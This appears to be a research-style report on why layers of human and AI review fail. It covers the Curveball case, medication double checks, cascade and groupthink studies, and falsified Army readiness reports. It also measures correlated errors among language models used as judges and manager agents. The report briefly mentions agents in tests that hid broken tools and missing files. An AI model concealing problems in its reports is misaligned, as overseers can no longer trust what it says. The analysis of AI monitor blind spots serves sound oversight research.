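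The Senate committee calls it "layering" when analysts build an assessment on earlier assessments without carrying forward their uncertainty. In its clearest example, analysts saw a certain type of tanker truck at an ammunition depot and took it as a sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq was moving chemical weapons, and then that it had resumed production and might have as much as 500 tons. But Iraq also used such trucks for fire safety. If each of these three inferences had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the chance that all three were right would be only 34%. The estimate's readers saw the conclusion without the steps that led to it.

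This is a human version of claim laundering. The agencies added some new material between 2000 and 2002, but not enough to justify changing "suggests" to "has".

### Where the doubts stopped

In the fall of 2002, the CIA again asked to question Curveball. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the German intelligence service met one of its representatives for lunch. By his account, the representative told him that Curveball was "crazy", had had a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the service would deny this if anyone asked officially. The division chief says he passed the warning to his superiors, his staff and the weapons center, but thought it was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence.

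On December 19, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle how far to trust Curveball. The division's group chief for the region argued that nobody had vetted him, and that his reports had improved over time and then tailed off once he had permission to stay in Germany. The weapons center's analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and confirmed by another source. Both women remembered a heated exchange. The assistant regarded the analyst as the "master" of the case, and his draft summary for McLaughlin played down the objections. The group chief says she then went to the head of operations, James Pavitt, and that he told her analysts should make such judgments. Pavitt did not recall the meeting but agreed with the principle.

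Accounts of the last weeks before Powell's speech conflict. The division chief says he struck Curveball's material from a draft and warned McLaughlin in person that Curveball might be a fabricator. McLaughlin did not remember this and said he would never have let the material through after such a warning. The division chief also says he told Tenet the night before the speech that the German reporting had problems, but Tenet denied being told this.

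Two other warnings are documented. On January 27, the CIA's office in Germany wrote that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's information. On February 4, the day before the speech, the employee who had met Curveball in 2000 wrote to the deputy head of the CIA's Iraq task force. He objected to making Curveball the "backbone" of the case and added that another source was a known fabricator. The deputy head replied that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said. He told the Senate committee that he took no further action because the analysts and his superiors already knew of the concerns, and that he had thought the remark about the fabricator was an exaggeration.

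Powell and his staff had spent several days at the CIA trying to remove every doubtful claim. On February 5, he told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had supervised a mobile plant and was present during production. The WMD Commission could not establish exactly why doubts about this source never reached Powell, but it found that the doubts became less pointed when people wrote them down and as they moved up the CIA's chain of command.

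Nearly everyone who might have stopped the claim relied on a check they believed someone else had made. Defense HUMINT and Pavitt left the judgment to the analysts. The division chief assumed there were other sources, and the deputy head of the task force assumed the analysts had resolved the objections. Having more reviewers therefore added much less protection than one would expect from their number.

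After the invasion, the claim seemed to gain support. US-led forces found two trailers in spring 2003, and in May a CIA paper presented them as probable weapons plants. Curveball recognized components in photographs, so he was vouching for the evidence that was supposed to confirm his own story. The trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

Analysts who went to Iraq learned that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, and travel records showed that he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA recalled his reports that May. In 2011, he admitted that he had made up the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein's government.

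### A dissent that reached the estimate

Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, mainly because it was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) did get its doubts into the estimate. It wrote that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case. It accepted the view of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". INR was right on all three points. The tubes were most likely for rockets, and the documents about a uranium deal with Niger were crude forgeries. One of them referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

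Recording the dissent helped only somewhat. The drafters accidentally put INR's comment on African uranium in the section on the tubes. According to *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, a post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, neither President George W. Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, read the whole estimate at the time. In January 2003, CIA analysts cited the uranium reports in response to a question from the country's top military officer but didn't mention the doubts. Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address that month.

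Powell left the uranium claim out of his UN speech a week later. He also told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, though he sided with those who thought they were for enrichment. He mentioned no disagreement about the mobile plants, on which no agency had recorded a dissent.

INR, the most skeptical agency on nuclear matters, did not object to the claim about the plants. It was independent enough to disagree, but it lacked the information that would have given it a reason to. The CIA had not widely shared its concerns about Curveball, and INR's biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that he had not known about Curveball's suspected drinking problem. Without Curveball, he said, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for such a program and was trying to buy components.

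### The dispute over the cause

The Senate committee blamed "group think", citing the psychologist Irving Janis, who developed the idea in the 1970s. It found that analysts, collectors and managers all presumed Iraq had active weapons programs. They took ambiguous purchases as evidence of weapons, and the lack of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding them. They assumed that sources who denied the programs existed were lying or ignorant. The agencies had procedures for challenging such assumptions, including devil's advocates and "red teams" that argue the other side, but nobody used them. Congress later required the agencies to use alternative analysis more.

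The political scientist Robert Jervis disagrees with this diagnosis. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011), he points out that Janis's theory of groupthink is about small, close-knit groups that meet face to face, whereas the analysts worked in separate and often rival agencies. The record of the December meeting supports his objection, since the group chief stated her doubts forcefully and lost the argument. Experimental support for groupthink is also mixed, which further weakens it as an explanation.

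Jervis argues that the analysts were wrong mainly because their belief was the most plausible reading of what they knew. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden his programs before and had obstructed inspectors at great cost to his country. The analysts then interpreted each new report through that belief, as people normally do, and failed to notice how much of their confidence came from the belief rather than the reports. On this view, better methods would have made the estimate less certain but would not have reversed it.

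The WMD Commission agrees that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq of having weapons, but it blames the agencies for more than overconfidence. It found that they collected too little intelligence, vetted their sources poorly, and did not tell policymakers how thin the evidence was. It also found that analysts came to presume what they had only suspected and disregarded evidence against it. In its view, the agencies should have come much closer to the truth. Jervis's account is persuasive for the estimate as a whole but less so for Curveball. The agencies could have tested his specific claims, since the image of the wall was available more than a year before the estimate.

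The role of political pressure is also disputed. Both inquiries found no evidence that it changed the agencies' judgments, but the WMD Commission relied partly on the analysts' assurances. The commission also reported a partial exception, in which the Energy Department rejected the main evidence for a nuclear program but still endorsed the conclusion. The department's analyst denied any pressure but conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and disagree.

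Jervis, too, doubts that pressure was the main cause, partly because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had weapons. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, at least on the mobile plants, because several of these services were receiving reports from Curveball and so were not independent reviewers.

Other critics object to blaming the intelligence agencies for the war at all. The National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* and the Duck of Minerva post point out that the government's public campaign began before the estimate existed. The Senate committee left the government's public statements for a later report, which it completed in June 2008. That report concluded that the available intelligence did not support several of the government's specific claims (Crail 2008, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq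 Intel Probe*). The committee's Republican minority rejected the report's conclusions.

Most of this criticism concerns why the United States went to war, whereas the inquiries of 2004 and 2005 mainly examined why the estimate was wrong. But the reply that the deputy head of the task force sent on the eve of the speech bears on both questions. He wrote that the "Powers That Be" probably did not much care whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. He had concluded from reading the newspapers that war was coming, and nobody had ordered him to hold back a warning.

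### The steps by which the claim gained authority

1. Defense HUMINT distributed Curveball's reports without vetting him, and CIA analysts accepted them because they were plausible.
2. Analysts treated evidence that he knew certain places as evidence that the plants existed.
3. Drafters dropped the warnings about a single, unconfirmed source and cited "multiple sources".
4. A fabricator's report stayed in circulation and counted as support.
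5. Officials who heard doubts softened them or did not pass them on, since they thought that someone else had dealt with them.
6. Powell, who had heard none of the doubts, presented the claim to the world as an eyewitness account.

Both inquiries chose this case because it went wrong, so it cannot show how often layers of review fail. Jervis similarly criticizes the inquiries for not checking whether analysts had worked the same way when they were right. The CIA may have trusted many truthful sources it never met, and its managers may often have been right to overrule a doubter. The case does show that several layers of experienced people can pass on a false claim even when some of them doubt it and have evidence against it. To measure how often reviewers miss a fault, researchers need cases that they did not select for failure and for which they know the right answer.

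## Experiments and field studies of human review

Hospitals come close to meeting these conditions. Nurses give medicines all day, and an observer can compare each dose with the prescription, whether or not anything goes wrong. For many medicines, hospitals also require a second nurse to check the dose first, so researchers can study whether this prevents errors.

### Double checks of medicines

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but the second nurse rarely worked independently. Far more often the check was "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew what the first had found and so would tend to look for the same result. Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of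 errors compared with a check by one nurse. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

Where double-checking was optional, Westbrook and colleagues found fewer and less serious errors in the doses that nurses chose to double-check. But these checks were not randomly assigned, and nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful in general. They may also ask because something about the dose bothers them, and a colleague with a specific doubt to settle is more likely to find a mistake than one who is only asked to confirm the dose.

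Other studies are largely inconclusive. Children's hospitals around the world have used double checks for decades, but *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) found only three good-quality studies among the 13 it reviewed. One linked double checks to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 examined whether double checks affected harm to patients.

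*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or rush the second check. Nurses get interrupted, cannot find a colleague, have too much work or think the risk is low. Two people who share responsibility may also rely on each other, and a junior nurse may hesitate to question what a senior one has prepared. Many studies count a check as done if the records show one, so they cannot distinguish a careful check from a signature alone.

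Manager agents are not interrupted in a crowded medicine room, but a company that limits how much text they may process per report creates a similar shortage of time. Priming applies to agents as it does to nurses, for example when a manager reads "the supplier confirmed delivery" before opening the log to check. It is easier to prevent with agents, because nobody on a ward can stop two nurses from talking. A system can give the second agent the order number and the question without the first agent's answer, then compare the two answers. Even then, two copies of one model may make the same mistake.

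### Following earlier decisions

The second nurse in a primed check resembles the second person in a cascade, who has some evidence of their own but also knows what the first person decided. Economists have tested the cascade model on people with a game that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt introduced in the 1990s. The experimenter secretly picks one of two urns. In one urn, two thirds of the balls are light, and in the other, two thirds are dark. Each participant in turn draws a ball, looks at it in private, puts it back and announces a guess about which urn was picked. Later participants hear the earlier guesses but do not see the balls drawn, and everyone earns money for a correct guess.

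Hung and Plott (2001) repeated the experiment in *Information Cascades* and observed substantial cascades. They also tried a version that rewarded conformity, to imitate proceedings in which people benefit from writing a report that matches everyone else's.

However, people follow each other less than the theory predicts. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments with almost 30,000 decisions, enough to work out which guess would have paid best in many situations, given how people behaved. When the best choice was to follow the others and ignore their own ball, participants did so only 44% of the time. The average participant gave up their own evidence only if the odds that it was wrong were higher than two to one, although anything better than even odds should have been enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Weizsäcker (2008) calculated that people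 in these situations earned 53% of what they could have earned, hardly more than by guessing at random.

This result was partly a product of the method. In a comment on the paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) point out that Weizsäcker estimated the value of each choice from the balls people happened to draw, although the participants knew the true proportions in the urns. In four of the experimental setups, the estimates wrongly implied that even the first person in line might do better to guess against their own ball. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the analysis with the true proportions, on a largely identical set of 30,683 decisions.

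| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed others when that was the better choice | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of being wrong at which half of people give up their own evidence | 68% | 61% |

In the corrected analysis, people earned 87% of the possible amount when they should have followed others and 93% when they should have trusted their own evidence. They still gave their own evidence too much weight, but this reduced their earnings only slightly.

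This stubbornness helps a chain of reviewers. In the earlier cascade example, the third person had a bad signal but adopted the thing because there was a 57% chance that it was good. Since 57% is below the 61% threshold, fewer than half of real participants would probably do the same. Someone who sticks with their own evidence loses a little on average, but later people can learn more from that decision than from a copy of the previous one. Human chains should therefore fall into cascades later than chains of perfectly rational people.

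People sometimes fail to notice when several statements repeat the same information. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker gave each participant a private number and asked for the sum of that number and all earlier participants' numbers. Everyone could see the earlier answers. If the first three people hold 3, 5 and 2, the right answers are 3, 8 and 10, because each person can add their own number to the previous answer. If the third person instead adds both earlier answers to their own number, they get 3 + 8 + 2 = 13, counting the first number twice. Three quarters of the participants used the right method, but the others neglected the overlap and gave earlier answers too much weight.

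This problem had a clear rule and a single correct answer. Everyday claims are harder to judge, and knowing the principle may not help. Yousif et al. (2019) studied a "false consensus", in which several sources agree only because they all rely on the same original source. People found it convincing even right after they had said that a true consensus was more believable. The readers of the Iraq estimate had even less chance to discount the repetition, because they saw "multiple sources" but not how much came from Curveball.

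Because no career or friendship is at stake in any of these experiments, the errors come from how people weigh information, and agents could make them too. The only habit here that protects a chain is overweighting one's own evidence, and agents that readily agree with what they are told may lack it. Double counting is easier to prevent in an agent system than in an office if every claim cites the observation behind it. Software can then count twenty approvals that cite the same order page as one piece of evidence.

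### Groupthink after Janis

Groupthink is supposed to arise among people who know each other well, whereas a cascade can form among strangers who never speak to each other. Janis derived the theory of groupthink from four American decisions that turned out badly: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defenses in 1941, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up as a fifth failure.

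In Janis's theory, the main precondition for groupthink is a close-knit group. The risk rises if the group is cut off from outsiders, is under stress, follows no methodical procedure or has a leader who pushes a favorite solution. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on dissenters and shield the group from unwelcome information. As a result, the group considers few options and makes no plans for failure.

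Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, object that the early support for groupthink theory came almost entirely from looking back at well-known cases. A later study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster illustrates the problem. The study coded 88 statements from the official inquiry and found twice as many that fitted groupthink as contradicted it. It conceded that, without a comparison group, the same statements might fit any theory of bad decisions.

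In *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, Esser (1998) judges a 1992 study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues to be the most rigorous study of historical cases. Tetlock's team used historians' accounts to rate how groups had worked in ten government decisions, then compared the ratings with descriptions of ideal cases of groupthink and careful decision making. They agreed with Janis about all seven of his cases. But of the causes they tested, only faults in structure and procedure predicted the pressure to agree; cohesion and stress did not. The agreement with Janis also deserves some caution, because the historians knew how each decision had ended.

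Laboratory experiments avoid hindsight. In one of the first, Flowers (1977) gave teams of students a school personnel crisis to solve. Some teams consisted of friends and others of strangers, and each had a leader trained either to invite opinions or to press for the leader's own solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

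Esser found much the same pattern across 11 laboratory studies, which offer little support for the role of cohesion. In three of them, members of cohesive groups held back their opinions less. A separate analysis of nine experiments found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. The evidence on leaders is more consistent. In an experiment by Leana (1985), groups whose leaders announced a preference early tended to adopt it, although their members privately agreed with the choice less than members of other groups agreed with theirs.

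Esser's review also describes a 1991 experiment in which people who expected to answer for their decision found it harder to agree, but made better decisions and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar effects for men but not for women. The review also reports a 1993 study in which groups that had to be unanimous made poorer decisions than groups that could decide by majority. This seems to contradict Sah and Stiglitz's calculation that requiring every reviewer's approval keeps out the most bad projects, but their reviewers decide separately. When members have to talk until everyone agrees, the rule may mainly put pressure on the last person with doubts.

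These experiments differ greatly from a wartime cabinet meeting. Most used students on short tasks, and people who have just learned that they are "compatible" may not be cohesive in Janis's sense. No study tested the whole theory. After almost forty years, researchers had adequately tested only a few of its 24 variables, according to *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011). Janis may still be right about some groups at the top of governments, but there is little reason to treat his theory as established for teams in general.

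The weak support for cohesion matters here because cohesion is the part of the theory least likely to apply to agents. A leader who announces the answer in advance can influence others without any friendship or fear. A manager agent does this whenever it writes "confirm that the deliveries are on schedule" instead of "find out whether the deliveries are on schedule", and a designer can test both wordings. Accountability is harder to copy because it works on people through their expectation that they will have to justify themselves. It is an open question whether telling an agent that it will have to justify itself has the same effect.

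### Army officers and impossible requirements

Unlike students in an experiment, who lose nothing by disagreeing with the leader, army officers can lose a promotion. They also have to sign for things they had no time to do. A 2002 study at the US Army War College found that the training company commanders had to provide would take 297 days a year, when only 256 were available. A company that did nothing else could complete at most 86% of it, yet commanders seldom had the option of reporting less than full compliance.

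Wong and Gerras (2015), in *Lying to Ourselves*, asked scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders, how they dealt with this. Most began by denying that they had ever filed a false report, but after about twenty minutes they started to describe cases. In one squad of nine, the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that everybody had a certificate. One company gave its quarterly training on sexual assault by telling its platoons over the radio, "Don't touch girls." Another reported for months that 90% of its vehicles were ready, although its captain expected them all to break down if anyone tried to move them.

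Requiring several signatures on a form may do little to ensure that it is accurate. Army officers must meet their superior for counseling in the first 30 days of a rating period and again every quarter. The officer, the superior and a more senior rater must all initial a form to certify that the sessions took place. Wong and Gerras write that the quarterly sessions hardly ever happen, and that the Army receives tens of thousands of untrue forms each year. People make up the dates, checking only that none falls on a weekend. Better detection would not help, because all three signers usually know that the certification is false.

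Reports also became more favorable for reasons unrelated to the facts. American units abroad rated the readiness of their local partner forces. According to one colonel, the ratings were poor when a new unit arrived and improved as it prepared to leave, which made its tour look successful. Personnel appraisals were lenient too. A promotion board found that raters had recorded sergeants as taller than they were, so that those who had gained weight still met the Army's standard for their height.

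The chain of command could produce errors even when no one was trying to look good. One brigade had to report on Fridays, so its battalions reported on Thursdays and their companies on Wednesdays, which meant the companies described events that had not happened yet.

Most of the recipients knew that the data were unreliable. Staff officers in the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras so, and one said that senior leaders took the numbers "with a grain of salt". Another admitted to having filed inaccurate reports in an earlier post. Experienced readers can discount figures they once had to invent, which gives some protection, but only to insiders. The same figures also go into answers to Congress, and readers who discount every report can't tell which of the units reporting 100% have really done the training.

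Wong and Gerras explain the false reports partly by workload and partly by competition. One officer pointed out that a commander who truthfully reports 85% looks like a failure next to those who report 100%. They also describe "ethical fading", in which people stop seeing a false signature as a lie. This happens more easily when someone ticks a box than when they talk to their superior in person. Many officers justified false reports by calling the requirement pointless, and one said that reports on enemy activity and casualties were accurate because everyone understood their purpose. But a senior officer recalled that troops had not reported contact with the enemy because they had to prepare a slide for each report.

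Wong and Gerras's study cannot show how common these practices are, because it did not use a random sample and gives no rates. Officers who share stories in a group may also encourage each other to exaggerate. But the central claim does not depend on their stories. In 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 sites where companies were preparing for deployment and found none where the companies could complete all their mandatory tasks. If the companies nevertheless reported full compliance, some of those reports had to be false. In 1970, a War College study had already called inaccurate reporting "rampant."

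Agents do not compete for promotion, but two of the Army's conditions can exist in an agent system: a task that the worker cannot complete and a report form with no place to say so. The agents that hid broken tools and missing files in tests were in a similar position. A manager agent that accepts only reports marked "complete" would probably lead workers to hide more problems, as would a deadline that forces them to report before their results are in. Manager agents also lack the Pentagon staff's experience of filing such reports, but the system can make up for this by giving them a record of how often each worker's past reports proved true.

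Wong and Gerras recommend setting fewer requirements, accepting honest reports of 85% compliance, and using samples or audits instead of signatures on minor matters. All three would suit agents, and audits would take less time than in the Army. An inspector has to travel to a motor pool to check whether the trucks start, while a manager agent can open a worker's log in seconds.

### The missing detection rates

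None of these studies measures what share of errors a human reviewer catches, which is the figure most needed for a comparison with agents. Westbrook and colleagues compared how many errors reached patients under different kinds of check, but that number also depends on how many errors the first nurse made. The urn experiments measure how people use other people's guesses, and the Army study describes reports that no reviewer seriously examined.

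We can therefore learn more from this evidence about when human review helps than about how well agents must perform to beat it. A second reviewer seems to help most when they have their own evidence and are free to disagree. Another signature adds little if the signer already knows the expected answer, and nothing if everyone involved knows the claim is false but cannot say so. To measure these effects, an organization would have to plant known faults in ordinary work, and in a hospital a missed fault could hurt someone. With models, researchers can plant thousands of faults and test the same reviewer on all of them.

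## Measurements of how often different models make the same mistake

Researchers can ask hundreds of models the same thousands of questions and count how often two models both answer the same question incorrectly. The results show how far reviewers that run on different models are from being independent.

### How to measure shared mistakes

How often two models agree is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistake, because it mostly reflects how accurate they are. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. Two models that also err independently but are each right only half the time match on 50%.

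One measure of shared mistakes is the correlation between two models' errors, which is above zero if they miss the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent. Another is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two measures, and the difference matters when a manager agent checks a worker's answer by redoing the task. Suppose a shipment of valves will arrive on Tuesday, but the worker reports Friday and the manager gets Monday. Both are wrong, but the manager still rejects the report because the answers differ. It would wrongly approve the report only if it also got Friday.

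Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, put both aspects into one number:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For questions with k options and models with accuracies a and b, chance agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1). Two models that are right on 70% of four-option questions would agree on 52% by chance. If they agree on 76%, κ is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Where possible, the measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so that a near-tie counts as partial agreement.

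### Better models share more of their mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Llama, rate how well the résumé fitted the job in 1,800 pairings.

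When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. The questions had three wrong options each, so choosing among them at random would produce 33%. Among the 349 models, the figure was 42%. The rate expected by chance was only 13% there because most of those questions had ten options.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even if they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, two with accuracy one standard deviation above average agreed about 13 percentage points more often than two with average accuracy, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. Among the 349 models, the same difference in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8. Some similarities had no visible cause. For example, one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer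 on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although neither company had announced a connection.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

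Two models can make fewer shared mistakes even as their errors become more correlated. If each errs on 30% of questions with a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 17% of questions. If each improves to a 10% error rate but the correlation rises to 0.6, both are wrong on only 6%. When one model is a manager checking the other's work, fewer mistakes therefore get through. However, the chance that the manager is wrong when the worker is wrong rises from 58% to 64%, so the manager catches a slightly smaller share of the worker's mistakes.

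### How a judge misestimates accuracy

Companies often use one language model (the judge) to grade another (the worker), and shared mistakes distort the grades. Suppose the worker answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the judge would answer 80 correctly, and the judge approves answers that match its own. If both are wrong on 15 questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of them, the judge approves 65 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so the worker's measured accuracy is 74% instead of 70%.

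The judge catches 21 of the worker's 30 mistakes, or 70%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6 questions and would give the same wrong answer by chance on 2 of them, so the judge would catch 28 mistakes, or 93%. But it would also reject 14 correct answers instead of 5. Correlated errors therefore make a judge more likely to approve both right and wrong answers.

If the two models swap roles, their agreement stays the same, so the weaker judge also gives the stronger worker 74%, which is now too low. Kim and colleagues observed this pattern in real models, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrating more accurate ones.

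Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark open-ended answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A company that rates AI workers by how often an AI manager approves their reports could therefore keep a less accurate worker over a more accurate one.

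### Many decision-makers on one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar models. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed its effect on hiring in 2021. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the theory, firms that share an algorithm are collectively less likely to hire the best applicants, because every firm overlooks anyone the algorithm underrates, whereas firms that use different methods give each applicant several chances.

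Kim and colleagues tested this with their résumé ratings. If 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants and rank them independently, only 0.3% of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. In a simulated job market where each firm hired one person, a single shared model led to the worst hires by human ratings. The best hires came when each firm used a recent model from a different company. These models were more correlated than a random selection, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

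### Nine judges and a thousand items

The panel that Kohli found to be worth 2.18 independent votes came from seven model families. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models erred on 28 to 36% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model, Qwen3-32B, which was right 71.8% of the time.

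All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have been missed by all nine. The models all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

On 22 of the 51 items, no answer had the support of half the annotators, so not all 51 were clear mistakes. But ambiguity does not explain the overall result, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed.

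Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable, so it cannot detect habits that particular people share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also suggests that people are more independent than models. The forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But the human range comes from earlier research, and a surprising event makes almost every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so the choice of questions could explain part of the gap.

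### A different kind of judge

Language models might share mistakes because they all work in a similar way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. They took the 12 mistakes Jev was most confident about from each of seven datasets, then looked at how GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had judged the same 84 cases in September 2026.

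The three models repeated Jev's mistake in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 50.3%, even allowing for common habits such as grading too strictly. A second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result in October, with a rate of 86.5% against an expected 47.9%. Rao and Callison-Burch note that such a judge could add accuracy only by being right where the language models are wrong, and that Jev rarely was.

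Human ratings served as the correct answers, but the raters had disagreed on most of Jev's confident mistakes, so some of these may be defensible. The most confident mistakes are also an extreme subset of Jev's errors. Across all of Jev's errors, the three models exceeded the baseline by 9 to 34 points, depending on the dataset.

### Faulty answer keys and tempting answers

If the answer key is wrong, good models agree on the right answer and seem to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" option. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

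Faulty answer keys could also make better models seem more alike. Suppose 2% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that each know 60% of the answers will give the same answer on about 35% of the questions that both appear to miss. For two models that each know 97%, the figure is about 93%, because nearly all the questions they both appear to miss have a wrong key.

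But faulty answer keys don't fully explain why models make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked 15 open-weight models whether statements such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" were true. These statements had hardly any labeling errors, but the models' mistakes still had a correlation of 0.28.

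Tempting wrong answers, however, mislead people as well as models. Examiners use the same measure to look for students who copy from each other. Thompson's *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989)*, an explanation of the method on a test-software company's site, gives the example of a question that half of the students answer correctly, while 30%, 15% and 5% choose the three wrong options. Two students who both get it wrong independently will choose the same option 46% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if the wrong options were equally popular. According to *Posts on psychometrics*, from the same company, one published method flags a pair for possible copying only if they chose the same wrong option on at least 75% of the questions they both got wrong.

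By that standard, the average of 60% that Kim and colleagues found would not be suspicious in two students. The 87% that *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports for 15 models would be, although the questions differ too much for a strict comparison. The human figures weaken the claim that models are unusually alike, but shared mistakes can still do harm. A manager that chooses the same tempting wrong answer as the worker will approve it, whereas a faulty answer key only causes two correct models to be marked wrong.

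Shared failures can become more visible when models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions in both formats. For every multiple-choice question, at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to write their own answers, they all failed on the same 10 questions. A model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still guess the right option, and with many models at least one probably will.

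Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. Pairwise correlations cannot show how many problems all the models fail. A company with several layers of AI managers would have to measure this share directly, because adding more layers cannot reduce it.

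### Choosing a model for the manager

Chen's correlations allow a rough comparison of managers. Suppose the worker and the manager each err on 20% of tasks, and the manager redoes each task without seeing the worker's answer. If their errors have correlation r, the manager is right in 0.8 × (1 − r) of the cases the worker got wrong.

| The manager runs on | Error correlation | Worker's mistakes that the manager would not make |
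| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker's own model | 0.80 | 16% |
| A sibling model from the same company | 0.40 to 0.53 | 38 to 48% |
| A rival company's model | 0.38 to 0.46 | 43 to 50% |
| A fully independent model | 0 | 80% |

The figure for the worker's own model comes from a separate experiment, so the gap between it and the others is approximate. Still, that gap is much larger than the two to five points between a sibling and a rival. The manager's actual detection rate would be higher if the manager and worker often made different mistakes on the same task. It could be lower if the manager reads the worker's answer first, as nurses do in a primed check.

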